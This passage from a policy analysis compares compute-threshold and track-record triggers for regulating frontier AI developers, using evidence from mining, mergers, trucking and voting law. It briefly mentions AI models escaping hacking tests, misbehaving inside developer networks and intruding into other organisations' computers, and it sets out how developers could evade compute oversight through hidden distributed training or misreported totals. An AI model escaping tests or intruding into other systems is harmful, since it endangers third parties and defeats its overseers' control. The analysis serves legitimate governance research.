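The bargain is reasonable because a typical first violation does limited damage, and the plant can still be fined and repaired afterwards. Suppose instead that each period of violation in Harrington's example carries a 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster and a 10 percent chance that inspectors catch the violator. The disaster would then happen before inspectors first caught the violator about 9 percent of the time. The firm goes back to violating after its release, so it would run that risk again on every round.

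The threat of preclearance might deter some first failures. Friesen's result assumes that a flag doesn't burden a compliant firm, but preclearance delays even a careful developer on every application. A company that expects to lose two months on each release has a reason to stay off the list. But this only works on risks the company sees and takes seriously, so it does little to prevent an accident nobody there foresaw. And an AI developer that believed its next model would cause a catastrophe would presumably hold it back even without the threat of preclearance.

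Mining data give some idea of how much a trigger misses if it waits for a serious failure. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) covers 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. In that time, 574 of the mines had a combined 668 fatal years, meaning years with at least one death. So only 94 of those fatal years, or 14 percent, came after an earlier one at the same mine since 2000. A rule that put a mine under review after a fatal year would have come too late for the other 86 percent, except at mines with deaths before 2000. To reach even the 14 percent, it would have had to keep mines under review for up to 12 years.

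### How much harm each trigger can reach

A short formula puts the two triggers on the same scale:

harm prevented = share of severe harm that comes from covered developers × fraction of that harm that review prevents

Nobody knows what share of severe AI harm each trigger would cover, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that developers with bad records would cause 30 percent of all severe harm, and developers above a compute threshold would cause 90 percent. If review prevents half of the harm that reviewed developers would cause, the record trigger prevents 15 percent of severe harm and the compute trigger prevents 45 percent.

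The advantage shrinks if developers can arrange to stay below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous.

| Share of the capacity trigger's coverage lost to evasion | Harm prevented by the capacity trigger | Harm prevented by the record trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 15% |
| Half | 22.5% | 15% |
| Two-thirds | 15% | 15% |
| Four-fifths | 9% | 15% |

The record trigger does better than the capacity trigger once evasion cuts the capacity trigger's coverage by more than two-thirds, from 90 percent to below 30. Developers can also evade a record trigger, by hiding incidents. If they hide enough to cut its coverage from 30 percent to 20, the capacity trigger has to lose nearly four-fifths of its own coverage before it does worse. These comparisons count only evasion that leaves the danger intact, because a developer that stays under the threshold by building a weaker model has also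 reduced the harm.

The quality of review can also change which trigger prevents more harm. A record trigger covers fewer parties, so reviewers can spend more time on each application, and they know what went wrong before. If reviewers prevented 60 percent of the harm they reached under the record trigger but only 20 percent under the capacity trigger, each trigger would prevent 18 percent of all harm. A legislature that adopts a broad trigger without hiring enough reviewers could get this result.

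The 90 percent is plausible if severe harm requires the most capable models and those models still take the most computing power to train. It is too high if much of the danger comes from smaller models or from people who modify downloaded models. The 30 percent depends on what counts as a bad record. Judging by the mining figures, it would probably be lower if only disasters counted.

### Do small failures come first?

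Defenders of a record trigger can reply that it need not wait for a disaster. If small failures usually precede large ones, counting the small ones can bring a developer under oversight in time. Prompt reports of OpenAI's May and June 2026 incidents would have done so before the attack on Hugging Face.

The idea has a long history in workplace safety. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich analyzed about 50,000 incidents and proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses. Many companies still set their safety priorities by this "safety triangle." His original data no longer exist, so nobody can check the ratio.

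Yorio and Moore tested the underlying idea by asking whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Mines with a death had averaged 5.5 injuries with lost or restricted workdays the year before, compared with 0.5 at other mines. This comparison doesn't account for size, and mines with more workers have more incidents of every kind. The second column of figures below adjusts for hours worked and for the other types of incident.

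| One more of these in a year | Multiplies the odds of a death the next year by | After allowing for size and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (could be no effect) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (could be no effect) |
| Reportable incident with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the predictive power came from mine size. A mine with about 2.7 times the hours worked had roughly double the odds of a death. This favors a capacity trigger, though hours worked in a mine measure exposure to danger far more directly than training compute does.

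A bad record still helped predict deaths. Mines that lost more than 100 workdays to injury in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines of similar size that lost none. Incidents without any injury also predicted deaths, though weakly, and a mine can have many of them. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later study of federal mine data, again found that lesser incidents can predict deaths a year later, with significant caveats.

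Construction gives more reason for doubt. Companies have cut minor injuries for decades, but deaths have proved much harder to reduce, which should not happen if the ratio between the two were fixed. Bayona, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Balanced approach to serious injury and fatality prevention*, attribute this to different causes. Deaths come from uncontrolled releases of large amounts of energy, such as a fall from a height or a dropped load, and preventing cut fingers does not make those less likely. The paper adds that an injury rate can take hundreds of millions of working hours to become statistically stable. A regulator would have much less data from a handful of AI developers with a few known incidents each.

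The same study supports record triggers in one respect. Among 31 utility and construction organizations, those with lower past injury rates gave better safety briefings before a job and controlled more of the high-energy hazards on site. A good record seems to reflect something about how an organization works, even if it cannot be used to predict a particular disaster.

Two disasters at BP show that a good record on slips and falls can reveal very little about the risk of an explosion. In March 2005, contract workers at its Texas City refinery had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, Insurance Journal (2012) reported. On April 20, 2010, executives flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico to praise the crew for seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work, according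 to NASA's *February Is For Remembrance*. The rig's well blew out that night and killed 11 workers.

There had been a more relevant warning six weeks earlier, when oil or gas pushed into the well, an event drillers call a kick. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, found that this kick went unnoticed for about 30 minutes and let in 35 barrels. Crews working for Transocean, the rig's owner, caught most kicks before 20 barrels had entered. BP required staff to report kicks in its incident reporting system, but nobody reported this one, and the team leader responsible for the well later said he hadn't known he had to. BP studied the kick but looked mainly at the geology, not at why the crew had reacted so slowly.

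Transocean had also had a warning from the North Sea, where the crew of its Sedco 711 rig lost control of a well after trusting a barrier that had passed its test. The incident led to 11 lost days and cost about 5.2 million euros. In the advisory it wrote for its Gulf of Mexico crews, Transocean called it simply a "well control event" and didn't mention that the crew had wrongly trusted the barrier. On the night of the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon crew made much the same mistake.

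Regulators can miss warnings even when they hold the records. American mine-safety law has had a record trigger since the late 1970s. If a mine shows a "pattern of violations," inspectors can order miners out of an area after any further serious violation. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) found that an error in the screening program had kept the mine off the list of mines with a potential pattern of violations. According to the Department of Labor (2010), the program had left out eight citations, and without the error the mine could have received a warning in October 2009.

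It is uncertain whether the warning would have saved anyone. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the head of the mine-safety agency said the error had made no difference because the mine had improved anyway. But at a U.S. Senate hearing a year later, a senator cited testimony that ignoring safety procedures had been normal at the mine. He also noted that the agency had never placed a mine in pattern status in 32 years, and he blamed obstacles that the agency itself had created.

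These cases suggest that a near-miss trigger's coverage depends on how much severe harm follows a relevant warning and how many of those warnings reach a regulator that acts on them. If 60 percent of severe harm follows such a warning and regulators act on half of the warnings, the trigger covers 30 percent of the harm, the figure assumed above. Perfect reporting and prompt action would double that to 60 percent. The remaining 40 percent would come from developers whose first relevant failure was the severe one, and only a trigger that doesn't depend on their record could cover that harm.

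## How each trigger is evaded

A compute trigger that covers three times as much as a record trigger loses that lead if developers evade two-thirds of its coverage. Nobody has measured how much they would evade, because no enacted AI law imposes a heavy burden on developers who cross a compute threshold. California requires covered developers to file reports, and few companies would redesign a model to avoid that. They would have a much stronger reason to do so if a law delayed every release for months. The best evidence of how companies respond to such burdens comes from the regulation of mergers, mining, trucking and voting.

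### Staying under a compute threshold

The simplest way to stay under a compute threshold is to train a smaller model, which regulators can accept because it is usually weaker. They should worry about methods that reduce the compute that is counted but not the model's ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning an already trained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a small trained model into a larger one, and using more compute each time the finished model answers a question.

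Developers do all of these things for ordinary commercial reasons. Building on an existing model is cheaper than starting again, and a model that reasons for longer gives better answers. A regulator therefore can't identify evaders by their methods, and a rule that required proof of bad intent would miss most of the models it was meant to cover. The count has to be the same whatever the developer's motive.

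When a company builds on an existing model, most of the compute has already been used, and the law must specify whether it counts toward the company's total. The July FRONTIER Act counts it, which closes this route but also covers small startups. Europe's one-third rule spares them, but a much smaller modification can still be dangerous. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into a model, though controls on the platform that hosts it may survive. A law with the European rule therefore needs another way to cover companies that make small but dangerous modifications, such as a test of what the modified model can do. It must also specify whether successive small modifications are counted together.

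A threshold that applies to each company separately gives companies a reason to divide the training among themselves. The July FRONTIER Act already adds affiliates' sales together in its revenue test, and a legislature could add up affiliates' training in the same way. That would cover companies with a common owner but not two independent companies working under a contract. Attaching the total to the model would cover both, because any company that trains the model further would inherit the earlier total. The second company would need to know that total, so the law would also have to require developers to disclose it when they pass a model on.

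Compute at run time is harder to deal with. In Ansari's example, an ability would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but a model trained with 10²⁴ might match it by producing many answers and choosing among them. Existing thresholds don't include this extra compute.

Cost limits this route for some developers but not for others. A company pays for training once but pays for run-time compute on every answer. A chatbot with millions of users would get very expensive, so its developer has good reason to train the larger model and accept the duties that come with it. Someone who wants only a few excellent answers, for instance to plan a single cyberattack, can afford the run-time compute.

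Legislators could put a second threshold on run-time compute, but a threshold on a service's total compute would mostly measure its popularity, and a limit on single requests would require companies to monitor what each customer does. The technology for monitoring models in use is further along than the law. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling them and finds that 15 already have commercial technology behind them, assuming the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable government running a model for itself.

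### Who checks the count

All of these patches assume that the regulator has an accurate number. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European, American and British approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None includes an independent way to verify that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every training run.

Cloud companies could use their billing records to track each customer's total computing use. Egan and Heim have proposed that providers do this tracking and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Software can also identify AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was right 95 percent of the time, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their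 work.

Each cloud provider sees only its own share of a customer's training, so a customer who uses several will look small to all of them unless a regulator combines their records. Cloud records also don't cover developers that own their data centers, so a regulator would need authority to inspect those developers' logs.

Misreporting is the only form of capacity evasion that leaves the model just as dangerous, because the developer trains the model it wants and reports a smaller number. The main deterrents are the fine and the risk of exposure, since a large training run involves engineers, accountants and hardware suppliers, any of whom might report the deception.

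### Hidden training runs

Compute thresholds also depend on very large training runs being hard to hide. Rahman (2026) used simulations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* to test this assumption. Developers normally train on chips packed into a few huge buildings, which outsiders can find from satellite images and power use. Newer methods let groups of chips in different places train one model over ordinary internet connections, exchanging updates only occasionally.

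Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed the rules of a proposed international agreement, which are much stricter than any now in force and would require owners to register even small clusters. He found that a determined, well-funded developer could still exceed every existing or proposed training threshold by using sites too small to require registration, and that technical monitoring alone would not reliably detect this.

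Rahman estimates that the hardware for evasion on this scale would cost about $31 million at Europe's threshold and $3.8 billion at the American one. At the European level, hidden training costs about three times as much as training in one place. He also estimates that a hidden run that reached the American threshold would produce a model only about as good as one a normal data center could train with a fifth of the compute. He thinks this measure is somewhat too harsh on the evader, and the figures at this scale are rough because the largest published run of this kind used about 0.5% as much compute. He expects the problem to grow because the methods are improving.

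Rahman mostly recommends measures that don't rely on detecting the training itself. They include a registry of who owns advanced chips and where the chips are, rewards for whistleblowers, inspections at short notice, and the kind of financial investigation that catches people who split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. These measures reinforce each other because a developer that scatters its chips needs more buildings, purchases and staff, which creates more ways to catch it. Rahman concludes that together they would make hidden training detectable again, though less reliably if the evader is a government. Chips already sold lack the features that would let a registry confirm their location.

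For now, an American developer would not need to distribute its training to evade the trigger. The federal duty to report large clusters ended when President Biden's order was revoked, so a company could train in an ordinary data center and not report the total. Distributed training would become the main worry only after a legislature had solved the easier problem of checking that total.

### What companies did at the merger filing line

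Merger law shows how companies behave when crossing a size threshold has consequences. Since 1976, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act has required companies planning a large enough merger to notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually for up to 30 days, before closing. Smaller mergers that harm competition are also illegal, but the agencies have to learn of them some other way.

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40 percent more deals just below the threshold than would be expected if companies ignored it. These deals more often had terms that left room to assign a lower value, including payments that depend on later results and jobs for the seller's managers. Afterwards, product prices and profit margins rose at both the buyers and their competitors. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient would normally hurt its competitors,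 so their gains suggest that competition had weakened.

Not all of these deals would have failed a review. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) reports that in 2020 the agencies investigated about 8.4 percent of deals up to $50 million above the line. If the deals just below it were similar, about one in twelve would have warranted an investigation, but the agencies received no filing to prompt one.

A second test came in 2001, when Congress raised the main threshold from about $10 million to $50 million (American Economic Association 2019). The FTC and Justice Department (2002) reported receiving 2,376 filings in fiscal 2001, about 52 percent fewer than the year before, even though the old threshold still applied for the first few months. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared the deals that no longer needed a filing with those that had always been large enough to need one. A change in the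 economy should have affected both groups, but mergers between competitors rose sharply only among the newly exempt deals, where investigations had fallen almost to zero. Wollmann attributes essentially all of the rise to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny.

Critics accept the numbers but argue that more small mergers between competitors do not by themselves show harm to customers (Truth on the Market, *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, 2019). That was a fair objection to the first study. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* later examined dialysis clinics and found that exempt mergers raised concentration and led to higher rates of hospitalization and death. This may be an unusually bad case, because dialysis patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it.

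Merger prices are a poor guide to harm. Buying the only rival clinic in a small town can hurt patients more than a far larger deal elsewhere, and getting the price below the threshold does nothing to reduce that harm. Compute is a better proxy for danger, so a developer that avoids an AI threshold by training less usually gives up some capability. The merger evidence applies more closely to methods that keep a model's abilities and lower only the compute counted.

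Even the form of a deal can take it out of review. Instead of buying Groq, a smaller chip designer, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, took a nonexclusive license to its technology and agreed to hire its key employees. According to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), the companies apparently made no filing, and in March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia suggesting that it might have broken the Act. The senators relied on a rule that requires the agencies to disregard arrangements made to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. An AI law could include a similar rule, which would help against crude schemes, such as a subsidiary set up to finish a training run, but officials would have to find the scheme and then prove its purpose.

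In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission resumed using a record trigger alongside the filing threshold. A company that had pursued an anticompetitive merger would need the agency's approval for any later deal in the same market for at least ten years, as Wollmann notes in his 2023 follow-up, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. To avoid that rule, a company has to keep the violation off its record, because lowering a deal's price does not exempt it.

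### Keeping incidents off the record

An AI developer usually knows about an incident before anyone else, and it may be the only party that ever knows. The merger data show what can happen when disclosure attracts a regulator. Before 2001, the numbers of deals with undisclosed and public prices rose and fell together. By 2011, Wollmann found, deals with undisclosed prices had grown by nearly 50 percent relative to the others. Companies that no longer had to report a deal to the government had become less willing to tell anyone its terms. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the five largest technology companies to list a decade of acquisitions, it found more than 1,000 they had not reported.

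A track-record trigger can give developers more reason to hide incidents, because reporting one can bring costly oversight. Suppose that preclearance would cost a developer $100 million in delays, and that a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming out. If the developer reports the incident, it loses $100 million. If it hides the incident, its expected loss is 20 percent of the combined cost of the delays and the fine for hiding it. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for reporting to cost less, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

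Legislators who don't want fines that large can instead make reporting less expensive. If a developer that reports promptly faces a shorter or narrower review that costs it $20 million, then reporting and hiding cost the same without a fine, and even a modest fine makes reporting the better choice. But the lighter review also protects the public less.

A developer can also keep its record clean by testing less. If it stops testing whether its models can hack, no model will escape from a hacking test, but the company will know less about what it releases, which would be worse than the incidents. A track-record trigger that counts testing accidents therefore needs a separate duty to run the tests.

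### Contesting until the finding is too old to use

Mine operators have a harder time hiding violations because federal inspectors visit and cite them, but they found another way to keep violations out of the record. Congress created the "pattern of violations" trigger in 1977, after explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Inspectors had repeatedly cited the mine, and its operator had fixed each problem and then let it return. The trigger exposed such operators to closure orders.

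The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which runs the inspections, took almost 13 years to write the rule that put this into effect. The rule, finished in 1990, counted only final citations, meaning those the operator had accepted or settled or a judge had decided, according to *Staying Off MSHA's "Naughty List"*, a guide for employers by the law firm Fisher Phillips. An operator could therefore keep a citation out of the count for as long as the case lasted by contesting it.

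| | 2005 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and orders under contest | Just over 4,000 | Close to 59,000 (about the start of 2013) |
| Average time from contest to decision | 214 days | 601 days (2011) |

The figures come from MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), which announced the repaired rule. Higher fines, introduced in 2007, were probably the main reason operators contested more citations, but the backlog also protected them from the trigger. By the time a citation became final, the conditions it described could be 20 months old. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that the independent commission that hears appeals later modified some of the citations behind MSHA's only pattern notice, issued in 2008, and that MSHA never enforced the notice.

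The old rule also required a warning before any notice. Between 2007 and 2009, MSHA sent warnings to 62 mines. Of those still operating at the next review, 94 percent cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 percent. But within about two years, 13 of the 62 had worsened enough to warrant a second warning. Harrington's model predicts this kind of behavior from firms that improve to get off a list and relax once they are off it.

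In 2013 MSHA began counting citations when inspectors issued them, contested or not, and replaced the warning with a web page where operators could check each month how close they were to the trigger. Operators objected that counting contested citations would punish them before anyone had heard their side. MSHA replied that an operator could ask for emergency relief from a closure order, with a first review of the request within 72 hours, and could avoid a notice by carrying out an approved plan to fix its problems.

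That October, MSHA issued notices to three mines in Kentucky and West Virginia, according to the Department of Labor's *MSHA issues first POV notices under new rule*. Serious violations at the 200 mines with the most of them fell by 54 percent between 2010 and 2016, according to Claims Journal's *MSHA Reports No Mines Eligible for a Pattern of Violations Notice* (2016). The new rule can't explain the whole drop, because three of those six years came before it and the worst mines in any year tend to improve somewhat on their own. Aggregates and Mining Today's *MSHA Sees Spike in Pattern of Violations Offenders* reports that MSHA issued no notices for more than eight years, from September 2014 to December 2022. This could mean that the threat of a notice was working or that MSHA had lost interest.

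A track-record trigger for AI would involve the same choice between waiting for final findings and acting on prompt ones. A frontier developer can afford to contest every finding, and 20 months spans several generations of models. Counting an incident when the regulator records it, with a fast appeal, avoids the delay, but sometimes a company would be covered and then win its appeal.

Companies often settle with agencies without admitting wrongdoing, so if a trigger requires an admission or a judgment, a company can pay to keep its record clean. The old mining rule avoided this by treating a settled citation as final, but it counted only serious violations, so a settlement that reduced a citation's seriousness removed it from the count. If OpenAI settled with California, the case would not count under a rule that required a court finding, but the settlement would not affect a rule that counted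 intrusions into other organizations' computers. A legislature that wants settlements to count should say so in the statute, though some companies would then fight cases they might have settled.

### Reopening under a new name

A trucking company that gets into trouble with safety regulators has been able to close, register as a new company and carry on with the same trucks. Regulators call these companies chameleon carriers. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 20 bus companies that had probably done this. One California operator had been ordered off the road for failing to pay a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations. GAO (2009) found a new bus business in a retail store with the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

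Three years later, GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) covered the whole industry. There were 759 new applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010 whose registration details matched those of an earlier company with a motive to disappear, such as a history of violations. Some were probably innocent, and proving that a company is a chameleon takes an investigation and a legal process. But 18 percent of these applicants later had severe crashes, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. Crashes involving the matched companies killed 217 people and injured 3,561 from 2005 through 2010, according to Truckinginfo's *FMCSA Urged to Step Up Effort Against Reincarnated Carriers*.

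At the time, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, checked for old identities only among bus companies and household movers, which made up 2 percent of new applicants. The agency adopted GAO's method of looking for a match and a motive, and in 2016 it extended the check to every applicant. Enforcement was harder to fix. In 2012 GAO reported that the agency had an unclear legal standard for proving that two companies were the same, a slow legal process and low maximum fines.

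A frontier AI developer could not reopen under another name unnoticed, because it would have to move its chips, staff, models and customers. It would find it easier to stay in business and have an affiliate or contractor run the dangerous tests. Nvidia's arrangement with Groq suggests that a buyer could also take a troubled developer's technology and key staff without taking on its record. A record trigger could deal with both by attaching the record to whoever controls the model and runs the tests, and by applying the search for a match and a motive to new AI companies, which are few enough for an official to check by hand. It would be harder to decide how much of a record should follow a handful of engineers who leave to start their own lab.

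### Voting changes nobody submitted

Officials covered by the Voting Rights Act could evade it even more simply, by changing a voting rule without telling Washington. In 1966 Mississippi let counties elect their supervisors countywide instead of by district. Where Black voters were a majority in one district but a minority in the county, they could lose their only seat. The state also replaced elected school superintendents with appointed ones in 11 counties, and made it harder for independent candidates to get on the ballot. It submitted none of these changes for approval, and its lawyers argued that the Act covered only rules about who could register to vote.

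The Attorney General was poorly placed to catch such changes because his staff was small and thousands of counties, towns and school boards could change their rules. By January 1968 he had brought one lawsuit to make a state submit a change. By the time the Supreme Court heard the argument that October, the Justice Department had received 251 submissions and withheld its consent once.

Voters sued instead, and in *Allen v. State Board of Elections* (1969) the Court let them do so in their local federal court, without going to Washington. They had to prove only that the state should have submitted a change, not that the change was discriminatory, and a judge could then block it until the state submitted it. The Court read the Act to cover even minor changes to election law. It also required states to submit changes in some "unambiguous and recordable manner," so officials could not claim that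 the Attorney General had already heard about them.

The ruling applied only to the future, and the Court did not undo the elections Mississippi had held under the unapproved rules. Its reasons included that the legal question was new and that the states had not deliberately defied the Act. Still, Mississippi had used the rules for more than two years without permission. By the 2000s, jurisdictions were sending the department thousands of submissions a year. Later extensions of coverage explain some of the growth, but that growth would have been much harder to achieve if only the Attorney General could sue.

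Either kind of trigger can fail this way, since a developer could skip a required filing whether the law covered it for its size or its past conduct. Private lawsuits like *Allen* would be harder to bring over a compute threshold. A voter in Mississippi could read the new election law, and a lawyer could quickly show that nobody had submitted it. An outsider can see that a company has released a model but not how many operations went into it, so private lawsuits would help only if developers had to publish that number. An unfiled internal test would be even harder to challenge, because nobody outside the company would know it had happened.

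### What evasion costs, and who can see it

| Way of evading | Cost to the evader | Effect on the danger | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model | A weaker product | Usually falls | Nobody needs to |
| Build on an existing model | Low | Little change | Anyone who can trace the original model |
| Use more compute at run time | High for mass use, low for a few answers | Little change for a few answers | The company running the model |
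| Report a false total | A fine, if caught | No change | Employees, cloud companies |
| Hide the training run | Extra hardware and a weaker model | Falls somewhat | Employees, chip sellers, financial investigators |
| Hide an incident | A fine, if caught | Rises | Employees, victims |
| Contest every finding | Legal fees | No change while the case lasts | The regulator, which can see the delay |
| Reopen under a new name | Low in trucking, very high for a large AI lab | No change | An agency that compares registrations |

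Hiding an incident is the only evasion method listed here that makes the danger worse, because other developers can't learn from a failure they never hear about, and the regulator can't require a repair. The company may fix the flaw quietly, but it can't ask outsiders whether the fix works.

Detection is mostly easier with the compute trigger. Large training runs use chips that somebody sold, power that somebody metered and buildings that outsiders can photograph, so a regulator with the authority to ask has several places to look. A model that misbehaves inside its developer's network may leave no evidence except the developer's own logs. If an incident reaches another organization's computers, the victim may notice it first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. A record trigger that counts intrusions into other organizations can therefore rely on reports from victims as well as the lab's staff,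 whereas one that counts failures inside the lab has only the staff.

Employees appear in more rows of the table than any other witness, and a legislature can encourage them to speak. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information and protects them from retaliation. The Senate has passed a bill that would apply the same approach to people who report smuggled AI chips, and Rahman proposes extending it to unauthorized training runs. The design isn't limited to compute, so it could also reward an engineer who reveals that her company left a break-in out of its reports.

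## How each trigger fares in court

Even a trigger that is hard to evade has to survive a lawsuit from somebody it covers. Shelby County, Alabama, sued in 2010 to end preclearance, lost in two lower courts, and won in the Supreme Court in June 2013 by five votes to four. *Shelby County v. Holder* is the leading American decision on when a legislature may require some parties but not others to ask permission, so AI developers who dislike a trigger will look to it first. Most of the decision won't help them, and they will do better with objections that were useless to Alabama.

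### The argument that ended the voting formula

Chief Justice Roberts began with the equal sovereignty of the states. The Constitution leaves most election rules to them, but preclearance made nine states get federal approval before changing their rules, while neighboring states could change theirs without it. Roberts accepted that Congress may treat states differently, but only if the difference is "sufficiently related to the problem that it targets."

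Justice Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the Court had settled this point in 1966, when it said that the equality of states concerns the terms on which they join the Union and does not limit later remedies for local evils. She added that Congress often treats states differently, as when it let Nevada keep sports betting while banning it in most of the country.

Roberts next required that a law's present burdens be justified by present needs. In Mississippi, white voter registration was 63 percentage points higher than Black registration in 1965, but by 2004 Black registration was about four points higher than white. The Attorney General objected to 14.2 percent of proposed voting changes in the Act's first decade and to 0.16 percent in the decade before Congress renewed it in 2006.

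Ginsburg thought these figures showed preclearance working. Abandoning it for that reason, she wrote, was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. Discrimination had also shifted from keeping people off the rolls to weakening their votes. Between 1982 and 2006 the Justice Department blocked more than 700 changes it judged discriminatory. In 2001 the white mayor and aldermen of Kilmichael, Mississippi, canceled the town's election after an unusual number of Black candidates announced they would run. The department made the town hold the election, and voters chose Kilmichael's first Black mayor.

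Finally, Roberts required the formula itself to fit the present problem. Voting tests and low turnout had pointed to discrimination in 1965, but by 2006 the tests were gone and turnout had risen. Congress had gathered thousands of pages of newer evidence but kept the old formula, so in his view the evidence could not justify it.

Ginsburg replied that because Congress was renewing a law, it only had to ask whether the covered places were still the right ones. The best evidence indicated that they were. Covered jurisdictions held less than a quarter of the country's population but accounted for 56 percent of the successful Section 2 lawsuits in published decisions since 1982. Shelby County was also an unsympathetic plaintiff. In 2008 one of its cities, Calera, eliminated its only majority-Black council district and held an election under the new map despite the department's objection, which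 unseated its only Black councilman.

Roberts did not think it mattered that a sensible formula might have covered Alabama anyway. If the police stop every redheaded driver, he wrote, a driver can object to the policy even if his license turns out to have expired.

Ginsburg had the stronger evidence about where discrimination was worst, but that evidence also shows that the defeat was avoidable. Congress could have included recent lawsuits and objections in the formula, which would probably still have covered many of the same places, for reasons a judge could check.

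The ruling left much of the Act in force. Section 5 remained but applied to almost no jurisdictions, and Roberts invited Congress to write a new formula based on current conditions. Justice Thomas would have struck down Section 5 as well. Bail-in and Section 2's nationwide ban on discrimination also survived.

### What the Court has done to the Act since

The Supreme Court has since narrowed Section 2. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), it upheld two Arizona voting rules and listed considerations that make such rules harder to challenge, including whether similar rules were common in 1982. But the Court still applied Section 2 to district maps in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), when five justices agreed that Alabama probably had to draw a second district where Black voters could elect a candidate of their choice.

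Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached a very different result in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after federal judges found that its earlier map probably violated Section 2. The Court ruled 6 to 3 that the new map was itself an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. Complying with the Act can justify drawing lines by race, but the Court held that the Act had not required the extra district, as the law firm Faegre Drinker explains in its summary, *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026).

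The majority reached that conclusion by revising the test for Section 2 claims against maps. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) says the change significantly narrows when voters can bring them. A critical essay in Just Security argues that the Court reduced Section 2 to a restatement of the Constitution's ban on purposeful discrimination, though Congress had rewritten the section in 1982 to cover discriminatory results. Justice Kagan, in a dissent quoted by the news site NOTUS, called the decision the latest chapter in the majority's "now-completed demolition of the Voting Rights Act."

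*Callais* weakens the obvious replacement for the old formula, though the case was not about preclearance. A new formula would most naturally count each state's recent violations of voting law, and it would have fewer to count if courts found fewer. Any trigger based on track record depends in the same way on how courts interpret the underlying law. If a legislature required AI developers to seek permission after two proved breaches of a safety statute, a court that read the statute narrowly could disable the trigger without mentioning it.

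### Which objections a company can raise

South Carolina also argued in 1966 that the Act denied it due process and was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular parties without a trial. Chief Justice Warren quickly rejected both arguments because these protections belong to persons, and a state is not a person.

A company is a person for most such purposes, but it isn't a sovereign. OpenAI can therefore raise objections that Alabama couldn't, but it can't claim the equal dignity that Alabama has as a state.

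A company that cannot invoke equal sovereignty must usually challenge unequal treatment under the guarantee of equal protection, which is weak in economic matters. The cable television law in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) required a franchise from operators that linked separately owned buildings but exempted those serving buildings under common ownership. The Court upheld the distinction because it could imagine a reason for it, and said that Congress's choice may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." A threshold of 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ operations would easily pass that test.

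The demand for present justification does carry over, but in a much weaker form. Justice Holmes wrote in *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) that a court could ask whether the housing emergency behind Washington's rent controls had ended. *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938) likewise lets a company show that the facts supporting a regulation no longer exist. But a company suing on this ground must rule out every other plausible reason for the rule, and few manage it. *Shelby County* would be a far better precedent for developers if a court decided that a trigger burdened free speech, because the government would then need evidence to justify where it drew the line.

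### A law that names its target

A law that singles out one company is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes the company. To decide whether a burden is punishment, courts ask whether it resembles historical punishments such as confiscation or a ban from a profession, whether it reasonably serves a purpose other than punishment, and whether the legislators meant to punish.

Congress has put named companies under something very like preclearance before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 listed twenty local telephone companies, all descended from the Bell monopoly, and barred them from selling long-distance service to their own local customers until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved. They had to apply state by state and satisfy a fourteen-point checklist, and the FCC had 90 days to answer. A federal judge in Texas struck the provisions down as a bill of attainder,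 but the Fifth Circuit reversed him in 1998 in *SBC Communications v. FCC*, and the D.C. Circuit rejected the same claim in *BellSouth v. FCC*. The companies controlled the lines into people's homes and could use them against rivals, so the courts saw the rule as a way to prevent future harm. The companies could also end the ban by meeting the Act's conditions, and by the end of 2003 the FCC had approved long-distance service in every state where they needed permission.

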